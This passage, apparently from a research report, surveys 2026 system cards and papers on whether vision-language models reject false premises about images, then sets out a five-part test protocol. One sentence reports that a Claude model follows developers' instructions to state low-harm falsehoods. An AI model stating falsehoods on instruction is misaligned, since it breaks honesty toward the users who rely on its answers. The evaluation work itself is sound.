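OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Its hallucination tests use conversations in which users had reported factual errors. A closer parallel to rejecting false premises about images is a test in which the model needs a search tool that is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That suggests progress in reporting that something is missing, but the test involves an unavailable tool rather than a false description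 of an image.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs, but more likely than recent Claude models to follow developers' instructions to state low-harm falsehoods. The card lists no test for false premises about images under honesty or multimodal ability. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, mentions resistance to false premises but does not indicate that the questions came with images.

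Other recent work covers slightly older models. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests several kinds of visual error in models up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, Moratelli and colleagues reported that 20 vision-language models usually failed to decline when the evidence they had retrieved was noisy or misleading. The newer models may do better, but general progress is weak evidence that they do, since GPT-5.4 corrected fewer false descriptions than GPT-4.1.

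### A short test protocol

A developer can use the same questions, prompt and settings to test a model before and after training. The prompt should not tell the model to look for false premises unless the finished product's prompt will too. Moratelli and colleagues point out that benchmarks go out of date as models' training sets grow, so the images and questions should be new.

For each reply, the judge should record separately whether the model rejected the premise, whether any correction was right, and whether it answered what could still be answered. Two judges from different model families are better than one, and people should check a few hundred of their labels, including replies to sound questions. The test itself needs five parts:

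1. **Matched pairs.** Use each question with one image that makes its premise true and another that makes it false. Report the rejection rate for each kind, and count a pair as correct only if the model handles both images correctly. A model that always accepts or always rejects then gets no pairs right.
2. **Look-alikes.** For each absent look-alike, ask whether it is there and then, in a separate conversation, ask a question that presupposes it. Ask the same presupposing question about the real object. Include wrong attributes, numbers and locations as well as absent objects, and report each type separately.
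3. **Several turns.** Begin with true descriptions, repeat one false description for several turns, and then return to true ones. Record whether the model ever corrects the error, whether it later accepts it, and whether it starts rejecting true descriptions.
4. **Blank and wrong images.** Send ordinary questions with no image, a black image, and a wrong image from the same subject area. Report these results separately, since a model can reject false premises well and still describe an image it never received.
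5. **Ordinary questions.** Take about 1,000 sound questions from the intended use and measure both accuracy and false rejections. Then estimate from a separate random sample of users' questions how many have false premises, and use that share to calculate the expected number of errors before and after training.
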